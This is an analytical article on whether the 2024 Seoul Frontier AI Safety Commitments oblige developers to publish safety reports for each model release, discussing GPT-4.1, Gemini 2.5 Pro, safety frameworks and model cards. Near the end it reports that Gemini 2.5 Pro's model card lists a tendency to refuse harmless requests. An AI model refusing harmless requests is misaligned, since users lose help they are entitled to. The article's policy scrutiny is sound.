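# Do the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments require documentation for every model release?

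## What the companies promised to publish

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The British and South Korean governments co-hosted the summit and announced the Commitments. The companies promised to assess their most advanced models for severe risks, to set limits on the risk they would accept, and to be open about how they do this. Critics have since cited the Commitments against companies that released a model and published its safety report late or not at all. The dispute is whether the companies promised a document for each model they release or only a general account of how they handle risk.

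The two-day Seoul meeting was the second in a series of government summits on AI. The first was at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu AI (China). Officials added more names to the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. Wilhelm (2025), writing in *AI Policy Corner*, counted twenty signatories by that April, including the chipmaker NVIDIA.

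The promises are voluntary, and the text provides for no inspector, no penalty and nobody to rule on a breach. Critics and companies can therefore only argue from the wording. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported at the time that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

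A safety framework is a company-wide document about severe risks. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, compares twelve of these frameworks. Most work in roughly the same way. Companies name a dangerous capability and the level at which it would pose a severe risk. Anthropic, for instance, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies then test their models for the capability. If a model reaches the threshold, they tighten security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and limit what users can get from the model. Nine of the twelve frameworks also contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

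None of this has to be about a particular model. Companies issue new versions of their frameworks over time. METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026.

In a system card, the developer describes one model's capabilities, limitations and safety test results. Google calls its version a model card, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) uses the two names interchangeably. The framework contains the rule, and the card contains the evidence that the company applied it to a given model. A company can easily have a framework but no card for its newest model. The terms "system card" and "model card" do not appear in the Commitments.

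### The passages on publication

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a plain-text copy of the full commitments in an archive of AI policy documents. The text consists of an introduction, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. The table includes the five passages that concern publication, along with Paragraph I, which doesn't concern publication but which critics rely on heavily.

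| Passage | What the companies promise | Date | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | To publish a safety framework | Paris summit, February 2025 | Company |
| Introduction | To announce changes of approach, with reasons | None | Each change |
| Best-practice list | To report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses publicly | None | "Model or system", with no "each" |
| Paragraph I | To assess risks (no mention of publishing) | Before deployment, among other times | Model or system |
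| Paragraph VII | To be publicly transparent about implementing I–VI, with exceptions | None | Unstated |
| Paragraph VIII | To explain what part outsiders play, if any | None | Models in general, and the framework |

The framework is the only document with a calendar deadline. The companies promised to develop and deploy frontier models responsibly, and "to demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing the framework. Paragraphs II to IV describe most of its contents. The companies are to set thresholds, explain how they chose them, give examples of intolerable situations, and say what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. The introduction allows them to change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change and their reasons.

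The best-practice list is looser. In it, the companies affirm their commitment to implement "current best practices" and give eight examples. The sixth is to "publicly report model or system capabilities", along with limitations and the uses for which the model is and is not appropriate. That item does not mention safety tests or risk assessments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, blurred this point by writing that the signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. This applies the wording of the best-practice list to risk assessments, which only the numbered paragraphs cover.

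Paragraph VII covers openness about risk assessment. The companies promise "public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)", with two exceptions. They may withhold information whose release would increase risk, and sensitive commercial information if the harm from disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Each company makes these judgements for itself. The transparency promise applies only to paragraphs I to VI, so it doesn't cover the best-practice list.

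In paragraph VIII, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models' risks, judging whether their frameworks are adequate, and checking that they follow them. Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that this only commits companies to explain whether they involve these groups. A company that involves none of them could comply by saying so. Because the wording refers to "their AI models and systems" in the plural, one statement of general practice would arguably cover all of them.

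In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system". Because the wording is singular, the duty applies to each frontier model separately, and testing last year's model does not cover this year's. But paragraph I does not require companies to publish their assessments. A company could test a model thoroughly, publish none of the results, and still comply with the paragraph.

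Google's first defence relied on this gap. When Nolan and Kahn asked in April 2025 about the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The campaign group PauseAI, which led the later complaint against Google, partly concedes the point. In its background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, it accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I by publishing late. It says Google "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII because the company would not tell reporters whether governments had tested the model.

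### Does the text require a report on each frontier model?

Critics seldom spell out the steps from these passages to a duty to document a particular release. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The Commitments require public reporting on each frontier model.
2. The model in question is a frontier model, meaning a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones.
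3. The company has deployed it.
4. The report is due at deployment.

If all four premises are true, a company that releases a frontier model without a report has broken its commitment on the day of release. Premises 2 to 4 depend partly on the facts of each case, but premise 1 depends only on the wording of the commitments, so testing it doesn't require settling anything about a specific model.

There is a decent case that the commitments require documentation for each new frontier model. Capabilities and limitations are properties of particular models, so a company that never publishes anything about a new frontier model has not reported that model's capabilities, whatever it published about earlier ones. The phrase "current best practices" also supports this reading, because there was an existing practice for it to refer to. Nolan and Kahn point out that Google and other leading developers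 had already pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models.

Paragraph VII adds to this when read together with paragraph I. If the companies must assess every frontier model and be publicly transparent about how they do so, then an outsider ought to be able to find out whether a company assessed a given model and roughly what it found. Stein-Perlman read the text this way from the start. He judged OpenAI to be "clearly failing" at paragraph VII because it had released GPT-4o with a statement that it had evaluated the model under its own framework, but had published neither the evaluations nor a report on the results. His reading deserves some weight because it predates the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost a year, so it can't have been made up for that dispute. But part of his complaint was that OpenAI had not published a "scorecard" of results, which it had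 promised separately, so his judgment doesn't rest on paragraph VII alone.

The wording of the commitments is the main problem for the claim that they require documentation for every model release. Paragraph I ties a duty to an individual model with the phrase "that model or system". The reporting item and paragraph VII have no similar wording, and neither includes "each", "release" or a date, although the earlier White House pledge did name releases and could have served as a template. "Implementation of the above" can also refer to a company's procedures as a whole. A company could give the public some transparency on implementation by publishing a yearly account of how it runs its assessments, who carries them out and what it does with the results, even if the account didn't discuss any individual model. The best-practice list also includes "to work toward information sharing" and helping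 to address the world's greatest challenges. These items are plainly aspirations, so it would be odd to read another item on the same list as a strict obligation that applies to every release.

Most people who summarised the Commitments did not mention a duty of this kind. The press release that closed the summit, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said that developers would publish safety frameworks but did not mention reports on models. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, spoke of transparency and accountability on the companies' "plans to develop safe AI". The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, listed the frameworks and transparency about implementation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a scholarly account of British AI policy, describes the agreement only as a commitment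 to develop and implement frameworks. Computer Weekly listed five of the eight best practices and left out public reporting. Even Stein-Perlman opened by describing the agreement as basically a promise to make "responsible scaling policies", the name Anthropic gives its framework.

Summaries leave things out, so a promise in the text counts even if a press release doesn't mention it. But few readers in 2024 seem to have thought that the companies had mainly promised documents about models.

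Under the Commitments, a signatory that releases a frontier model should at some point tell the public what the model can do and where it falls short. It should also let the public see that it assessed the risks, unless one of the exceptions in paragraph VII applies. Never publishing anything about a frontier model would be very hard to reconcile with the text. However, the text does not require a separate safety report for each model, and it does not set a form, length or list of contents for public reporting. One document could cover several models, and a blog post might well be enough for capabilities and limitations.

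PauseAI's open letter, the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (August 2025), which 63 British parliamentarians signed, draws on paragraphs I, VII and VIII of the Commitments. It does not base its case on the reporting item, which is a little surprising, because that item comes closer than any other to naming a public report on a model. The letter also asks Google DeepMind for a timeline for safety evaluation reports on "all future models". The Commitments contain no such timeline, so if Google agreed, it would be promising something more definite than it promised in Seoul. PauseAI could ask for a schedule even if the reports were already due, so the request is not an admission that they are optional.

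A company can take on a firmer duty by promising in its own framework to publish results for each model. By May 2024, Anthropic had committed to publishing its risk-assessment methods and results "where possible", and OpenAI had its scorecard. If a company breaks such a promise, outsiders can say it failed to follow its own framework without having to interpret "publicly report". But the company can also rewrite the promise. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. Those commitments concerned pausing rather than reporting, but the Seoul Commitments don't protect reporting promises any better.

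### How far the companies kept the framework promise

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker after the deadline of 10 February 2025 and gave the signatories letter grades. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The ITU later summarised the tracker's result as six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short. Since no company scored above a B-, "fully met" is better read as meaning that a company had published a framework with the required parts,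 whatever their quality.

The number of published frameworks rose during 2025 and then seems to have stalled. By December 2025, METR knew of frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: ten of the original sixteen, plus NVIDIA and the coding company Magic. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's list of who has published what, named six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The newest full count is in a June 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. It gives the same total, with eight of the twenty signatories lacking a framework, including all three Chinese ones. Academic papers take months to appear, so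 this count may date from the same time as METR's.

Publishing a framework also demands little of a company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave the twelve documents low scores on 65 weighted criteria covering how the companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The researchers allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also found the commitments so vague that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept them. By July 2026, more than a year after the Seoul deadline, five of the largest developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published fuller versions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The index links these versions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. It describes the frameworks as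 still having "weak teeth", as some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who decides.

The Midas Project, METR, and Stelling and colleagues all counted or graded frameworks, and none of them kept a tally of missing system cards. The Midas Project described the Seoul promise as one to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies, and METR describes it as an agreement to publish a safety framework. This is some evidence that the organisations watching most closely understood Seoul as a promise about company policy, but it is limited because people who build trackers choose things they can count. Each company had to produce one framework by one date, whereas the Midas Project would have had to decide which models needed a system card before it could list the overdue ones.

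## Which models and updates count as frontier

The Commitments cover a release only if the second premise holds, that the model is a frontier model. To count as frontier AI, a model or system must be highly capable and general-purpose, handle many kinds of task, and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The next sentence in AGORA's copy adds that references to models or systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only". This limits the reporting item on the best-practice list, which mentions a "model or system" without the word "frontier" and would otherwise seem to cover everything a company releases. If a model falls outside the definition, the company has not promised a risk assessment or a public account of it.

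### What the definition leaves open

A model counts as frontier by comparison with "the most advanced models", so the threshold rises as those models improve. The companies did not specify a date for the comparison, whether a model stops being frontier once a rival overtakes it, or whether the comparison includes models that a developer has built but not yet released.

"Match" is also hard to pin down. It seems more natural to read it as allowing some distance from the top, though the text sets no limit. A strict reading would cover only the few models tied for first place, but the signatories included Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which were not obviously at the front of the field in 2024. It would be odd for them to promise safety frameworks for models they didn't have, although they may have been signing up for models they hoped to build.

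A model can also lead at programming but trail at mathematics, and the definition doesn't specify whether a frontier model must match the leading models in everything or only in some important areas. Nobody is responsible for deciding such cases, so in practice each developer decides for its own models.

The Commitments do not mention updates. The closest wording is in paragraph I, where the companies promise to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle". A model's lifecycle naturally includes changes after launch, so a company that substantially retrains a frontier model can't easily rely on its old assessment. But that paragraph doesn't require the company to publish a new one.

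### GPT-4.1

The best-known argument over the word "frontier" began on 14 April 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano. It offered them only through its API, which developers use to build products on its models. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI released the model without a safety report because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI did not plan a separate system card.

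In its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI was less modest about the model's abilities. It called GPT‑4.1 "a leading model for coding" and compared it with several other OpenAI models, including o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer.

| Test (% correct) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
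| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 86.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |

GPT-4.1 was therefore the best of these models on a standard programming test but well behind the reasoning models in science and mathematics. OpenAI left other companies' models out of the comparison. In *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.9% on MultiChallenge, which tests instruction-following over long conversations, while GPT-4.1 scored 38.3%. Two days after the launch, OpenAI released o3, a stronger reasoning model.

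GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model if the term requires matching the leaders across the board, but it has a claim if leading in one important area is enough. OpenAI's answer that it was not one is defensible under the Seoul definition, and probably the better reading. That answer looks less principled because OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 but had published one in February 2025 for GPT-4.5, the model it replaced, even though GPT-4.5 was only a research preview. The GPT-4.5 system card (2025) describes the model as OpenAI's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and reports no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. The GPT-4.1 launch post then announced that GPT-4.5 would leave the API because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost.

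In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the release of GPT-4.1 without mentioning the Seoul commitments. The spokesperson cited two other documents, including the new version of OpenAI's safety framework, which covers updates only if they have a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI published that version on 15 April, the day after it launched GPT-4.1, so the rule was not yet public at launch. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes the o3 launch as the first under the new rules.

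The other document was a 2023 blog post in which OpenAI limited its promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* traces that phrase to the pledges that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. The phrase is narrower than the Seoul definition, which also covers models that only equal the current best. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023) instead used the most advanced model of the company making the promise as the benchmark. OpenAI signed the Seoul text after the July 2023 pledge, so it can't use the earlier wording to narrow what it promised in Seoul.

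The critics didn't cite Seoul either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on selected examples. He accepted that people could disagree about the need for such tests, but wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped a commitment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were launching models without the documentation they had promised. She also criticised the framework's focus on "frontier" models, saying companies had used technical definitions of the word as an excuse not to publish evaluations. Mowshowitz thought GPT-4.1 added very little risk to what was already available, but disliked the precedent. He appealed to custom, saying that leading developers used to publish a card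 for any model that was "plausibly frontier", while OpenAI had not offered even one sentence on safety.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is still indirectly linked to the Seoul Commitments. In the UK government's press release announcing the Commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI's Anna Makanju described them as promoting safety practices "like the Preparedness Framework". OpenAI would presumably answer a complaint based on the Commitments by saying that it had followed that framework.

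SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI, built a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. The testers got better results after they spent four to five hours rewriting the instructions from scratch to follow OpenAI's recommendations. None of this is close to a severe risk in the Seoul sense, and SplxAI has an interest in finding problems. But a customer upgrading from GPT-4o would want to know about this kind of limitation, and the best-practice list includes public reporting of limitations.

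OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* quotes OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, presenting it as a model built for developers. On 14 May OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results that it promised to update periodically. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* lists GPT-4.1 among the models on the hub. Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* describes the hub's four kinds of test, which covered harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations, and whether the model prioritizes the right instructions when they conflict. OpenAI described the results as a snapshot and not its full safety work.

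If GPT-4.1 was a frontier model after all, OpenAI came fairly close to the reporting described in the best-practice list, since it reported the model's capabilities at length on launch day and some of its limitations a month later. But the hub's tests cover how a model behaves with users, not whether it could give real help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so they would do little to meet the promise in paragraph VII to be transparent about how the company assesses severe risks.

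### Four kinds of release

GPT-4.1 is a hard case partly because it fits several descriptions at once. It helps to apply the definition to simpler cases, first literally and then in light of its purpose. The companies wrote the Commitments to manage severe risks, and in the government's press release, supporters spoke of "their most powerful systems" and "the most capable AI systems". Read in light of that purpose, whether a release counts as frontier depends on whether it could pose a severe risk that the company has not already assessed.

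| Release | Literal reading | Reading by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper model below the company's best | Not covered, unless it still matches the most advanced models | Usually not covered |
| A small update to the company's best model | Covered, if the best model is itself frontier | Covered if the update could change the risk |
| A fine-tuned or specialised variant | Covered only if it is still general-purpose and still matches the leaders | Covered if the changes add a dangerous ability or weaken safeguards |
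| A mid-range model that outscores last year's leader | Not covered | Arguable |

The two readings mostly lead to the same result for the cheaper model, since a company that has assessed its strongest model has usually learned what it needs to know about the weaker ones. However, Mowshowitz observed that lower cost and higher speed can make a harmful use practical when it wasn't before, so assessing the strongest model may not be enough.

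Read literally, the Commitments are most demanding for small updates. If a company's best model is among the most advanced in the world, a slightly better version is too, and the text has no exemption for minor changes. The company's best reply is that the update is still the same model, which it has already assessed. That is plausible for a bug fix but much less so for months of further training. Even then, a short note on what changed and which earlier results still hold should be enough, because the Commitments don't set a form for reporting.

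Whether a specialised variant counts as frontier depends mostly on whether it is still "general-purpose". A version of a frontier chatbot tuned for programmers is, but a model that only designs proteins is not, however dangerous it might be. Appealing to the commitments' purpose can't justify including the protein model, because that would ignore their wording. At most, their purpose can settle doubtful cases, such as a general model tuned heavily for biology.

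GPT-4.1, the mid-range model, shows how much the moving standard matters. OpenAI said it outperformed GPT-4o "across the board", and GPT-4o was the company's newest model when it signed the Commitments. A model with GPT-4.1's abilities would almost certainly have counted as frontier then, but eleven months later OpenAI could say that GPT-4.1 did not. Someone who interprets the Commitments by their purpose could object that a model's ability to cause harm doesn't shrink because other models have improved. The reply is that another model adds little risk once comparable ones are widely available, but this holds only if somebody assessed the earlier models properly and the new one has safeguards at least as strong.

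### When companies retest an updated model

Companies have had to settle in their own rules what the Commitments leave open. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, with o1 and o3 as the examples. It also applies to:

- agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including significant ones that OpenAI uses only internally
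- existing models whose conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer fit, for instance because OpenAI releases the weights
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

According to a footnote, fine-tuned or distilled versions of a model that did not reach the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

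This is close to the reading by purpose, and it is a sensible way to use limited testing time, but a company can't know that an update is unexpectedly capable without testing it at least a little. The rule on publication is looser still. OpenAI promises to release its test results and its reasons for deploying for "major deployments", but it doesn't explain in the passage what makes a deployment major. A company could comply fully with this rule and publish nothing about a model like GPT-4.1.

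OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 in response to new laws in California and the European Union. It relies on the legal definitions of a covered model, which use thresholds of computing power. Unlike the standard in the Seoul definition, a fixed threshold does not rise when a competitor releases a better model. For covered models, OpenAI writes a report on its risk assessment and publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". This promise is much clearer about timing than the commitments OpenAI signed in Seoul.

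The rules for later versions are more flexible. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update the report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. Every six months it will decide whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. An updated model "may" receive lighter tests. OpenAI can therefore release a minor update without a new report if it judges the change immaterial.

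The older framework has stayed in force alongside the new one. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also used to include a comparative test, which required a full new assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to be fully assessed. For Claude Opus 4.1, an update from August 2025, Anthropic published an addendum to an existing system card, and it has since begun issuing periodic risk reports. An addendum seems a reasonable way to document a small update, because readers learn what changed and the company doesn't have to repeat everything.

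### What companies publish for point releases

By 2026 Google and OpenAI were documenting many models that the Commitments, read literally, would not cover. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has sixteen Gemini entries dated 2026. Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, four point releases in Google's faster and cheaper line, each have a card, dated from 19 May to 2 September. Specialised models that generate images, handle speech or control robots also have cards, and one card covers four audio models. The dates show when Google published or last updated a card, so they don't establish that each card was ready at launch.

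The copy of the list from 23 November 2026 includes Gemini 4 Argon but not Gemini 4 Neon, which Google had released five days earlier. Google may have published a card for Neon without yet adding it to the list, or put the card elsewhere, so Neon's absence is not evidence that Google released the model without one.

OpenAI's practice has moved in the same direction since GPT-4.1. It published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* in May 2026. The second includes tests on jailbreaks, health questions and conversations about mental health. Smaller models can share a document with larger ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* puts results for smaller models in an appendix and names one of these models as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano.

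Reading "current best practices" to include those of 2026 wouldn't turn this practice into a duty for cheaper or mid-range models, because the best-practice list covers only frontier models. That reading would support a complaint about a frontier model whose developer published less than its competitors do. Google wouldn't break its Seoul promise if it stopped publishing cards for Flash models that fall short of the most advanced models.

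## Whether an experimental release is a deployment, and when a report is due

The argument's two remaining premises are that the company has deployed the model and that its report is due at deployment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good test of both because hardly anyone disputes that it was a frontier model. Google announced that it beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". In the results Google later published, the model led on science questions and competition mathematics when each model had a single attempt, though Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on real software problems (70.3% against 63.8%). People disagree about whether the label "experimental" changed what Google owed the public, and about how long Google could wait before publishing anything about safety.

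### What Google published, and when

Most of these dates come from TIME's report of 29 August 2025 and PauseAI's background paper. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the government body that tests advanced models.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model, with no safety documentation |
| Days later | Google opens the model to all its free users |
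| 2 April | A spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, says there is no report because the release is "experimental" |
| 16 April | Google publishes the first model card, 22 days after release, with no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | Google publishes a 17-page version with results on dangerous capabilities and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
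| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes the parliamentarians' letter, and TIME reports Google's statement that UK AISI received the model only after 25 March |

The accounts differ on a few details. PauseAI says anyone could use the model for free from 25 March, while TIME says it reached free users some days later. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the first model card had six pages, while TIME reports eight. Eight is correct, since Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages. TIME and Nolan also place the Seoul summit in February 2024, but AGORA dates the Commitments to 21 May 2024.

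### Does "experimental" mean "not deployed"?

Under the policy Doshi described to the news site TechCrunch, Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves the model before the full launch. It then publishes a card describing the safety tests it has already run. This is a reasonable way to develop a product, and a company might well prefer not to write a full report on a version it expects to replace within weeks. Doshi didn't suggest that the "experimental" label excused Google from testing.

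Calling the release "limited" is questionable. TIME noted that Google had opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi spoke, and had posted on X that it wanted to reach more people "asap". The parliamentarians argued in their open letter that a developer has deployed a frontier system "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it.

The parliamentarians' argument is stronger. Paragraph I puts the risk assessment before deployment, presumably because people can misuse a model as soon as they have it, whatever the developer calls the release. If experimental releases didn't count as deployments, a company could avoid the paragraph indefinitely by keeping the label. Something similar has happened with model cards. Google DeepMind's list has cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google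 released only as an experiment.

Google's model card also makes it hard to treat the experimental version as a separate, unfinished model. The card is for the "Preview" of 16 April, but its benchmark scores come from the experimental version of 25 March, and Google describes them as results "as of March 2025". The scores support PauseAI's claim that the two versions were essentially the same. They date from March, so Google had much of the material on capabilities about three weeks before it published the card.

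However, Google loses little by conceding that it deployed the model on 25 March, because it maintains that it had already done the assessment. Critics still need the fourth premise to show that deployment created a duty to publish. Google's August statement to TIME didn't use the experimental defence.

### How long a company can wait

Neither the reporting item on the best-practice list nor paragraph VII sets a deadline. Zach Stein-Perlman raised this objection in an online discussion after the letter appeared. He argued that Google had promised to report a model's capabilities publicly, but not necessarily on release day, so it hadn't necessarily broken that promise. He allowed that Google might have broken paragraph I, depending on the facts and on what counts as assessing risk.

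Stein-Perlman also had doubts about the campaign itself. He thought public release was a bad time to require reports, partly because most of the risk comes from companies using their models internally. He ranked Google no lower than third among developers for publishing evaluation results, with Meta and xAI far behind. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his organisation was also concerned about other companies and had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

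Stein-Perlman's objection is somewhat inconsistent with his earlier judgment on GPT-4o, since he gave OpenAI little time to publish before concluding that it was failing to meet paragraph VII.

Some of the letter's defenders appealed to how people ordinarily understand a promise. They argued that most people would take a promise of public reporting to mean reporting in time to be useful, which would naturally be when the public gets the model. A company that knows how people will understand its words shouldn't adopt a narrower meaning later. If Google had wanted a two-month grace period, it could have said so when it signed.

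This is persuasive about what the public could fairly expect, but less so about what the companies promised. The drafters tied assessment to deployment in Paragraph I with the phrase "before deploying", and they could have done the same for reporting but didn't. Still, someone who makes a promise without setting a date should normally keep it within a reasonable time, and a report on a model loses value every week that people use the model without it.

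Another defender said the main complaint was about testing, not the delay itself. Google had promised to test the model before release, and the late report suggested that it hadn't tested thoroughly. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology had raised the same suspicion in April, writing on X that the lack of key results suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before release, and perhaps still hadn't. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google had finished its tests and was holding back the results until the full release.

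The innocent explanation fits what Doshi had said two weeks earlier. A late report is only weak evidence of thin testing, since a company can finish its tests and still take weeks to write up the results and approve the text. Google's card describes evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) "prior to release". But nobody outside Google could check this in April 2025, and Google had not yet published what it found on severe risks.

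After a defender pointed to the clause-by-clause case and Google's admission about UK AISI, Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything. He agreed that, on balance, Google hadn't fully complied with the Seoul Commitments over Gemini 2.5, but added that perhaps he didn't care much about these particular commitments.

He still preferred a deadline of one month after external release, because he expected a release-day deadline to make companies rush their evaluations and force safety staff to prioritise badly. By his standard, Google's first card was on time, and the fuller document, published after 34 days, was slightly late.

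A month's grace is sensible for the write-up but harder to justify for the tests, which paragraph I already requires before deployment. Models are also now released so quickly that a report published a month after release may describe a model that its developer has already surpassed. Google, for example, announced Gemini 4 Carbon 15 days after it had opened its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, to the wider public (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*).

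The fourth premise therefore does not hold in the form critics need. The Commitments support expecting a report within a reasonable time, and 22 days is not long enough to clearly violate them.

### The other charges against Google

PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed politicians asking for signatures. TIME and Nolan reported 60 signatories, while the letter's page lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul, and had earlier called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate". The text of the commitments only weakly supports the charge of late publication, but the signatories and other critics made three other charges.

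The first card was fairly good measured against the best-practice list. It compares the model's scores with those of five rivals, names suitable uses such as advanced coding, and lists limitations such as hallucinations and a tendency to refuse harmless requests. Bankston, however, called it "meager documentation" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency.

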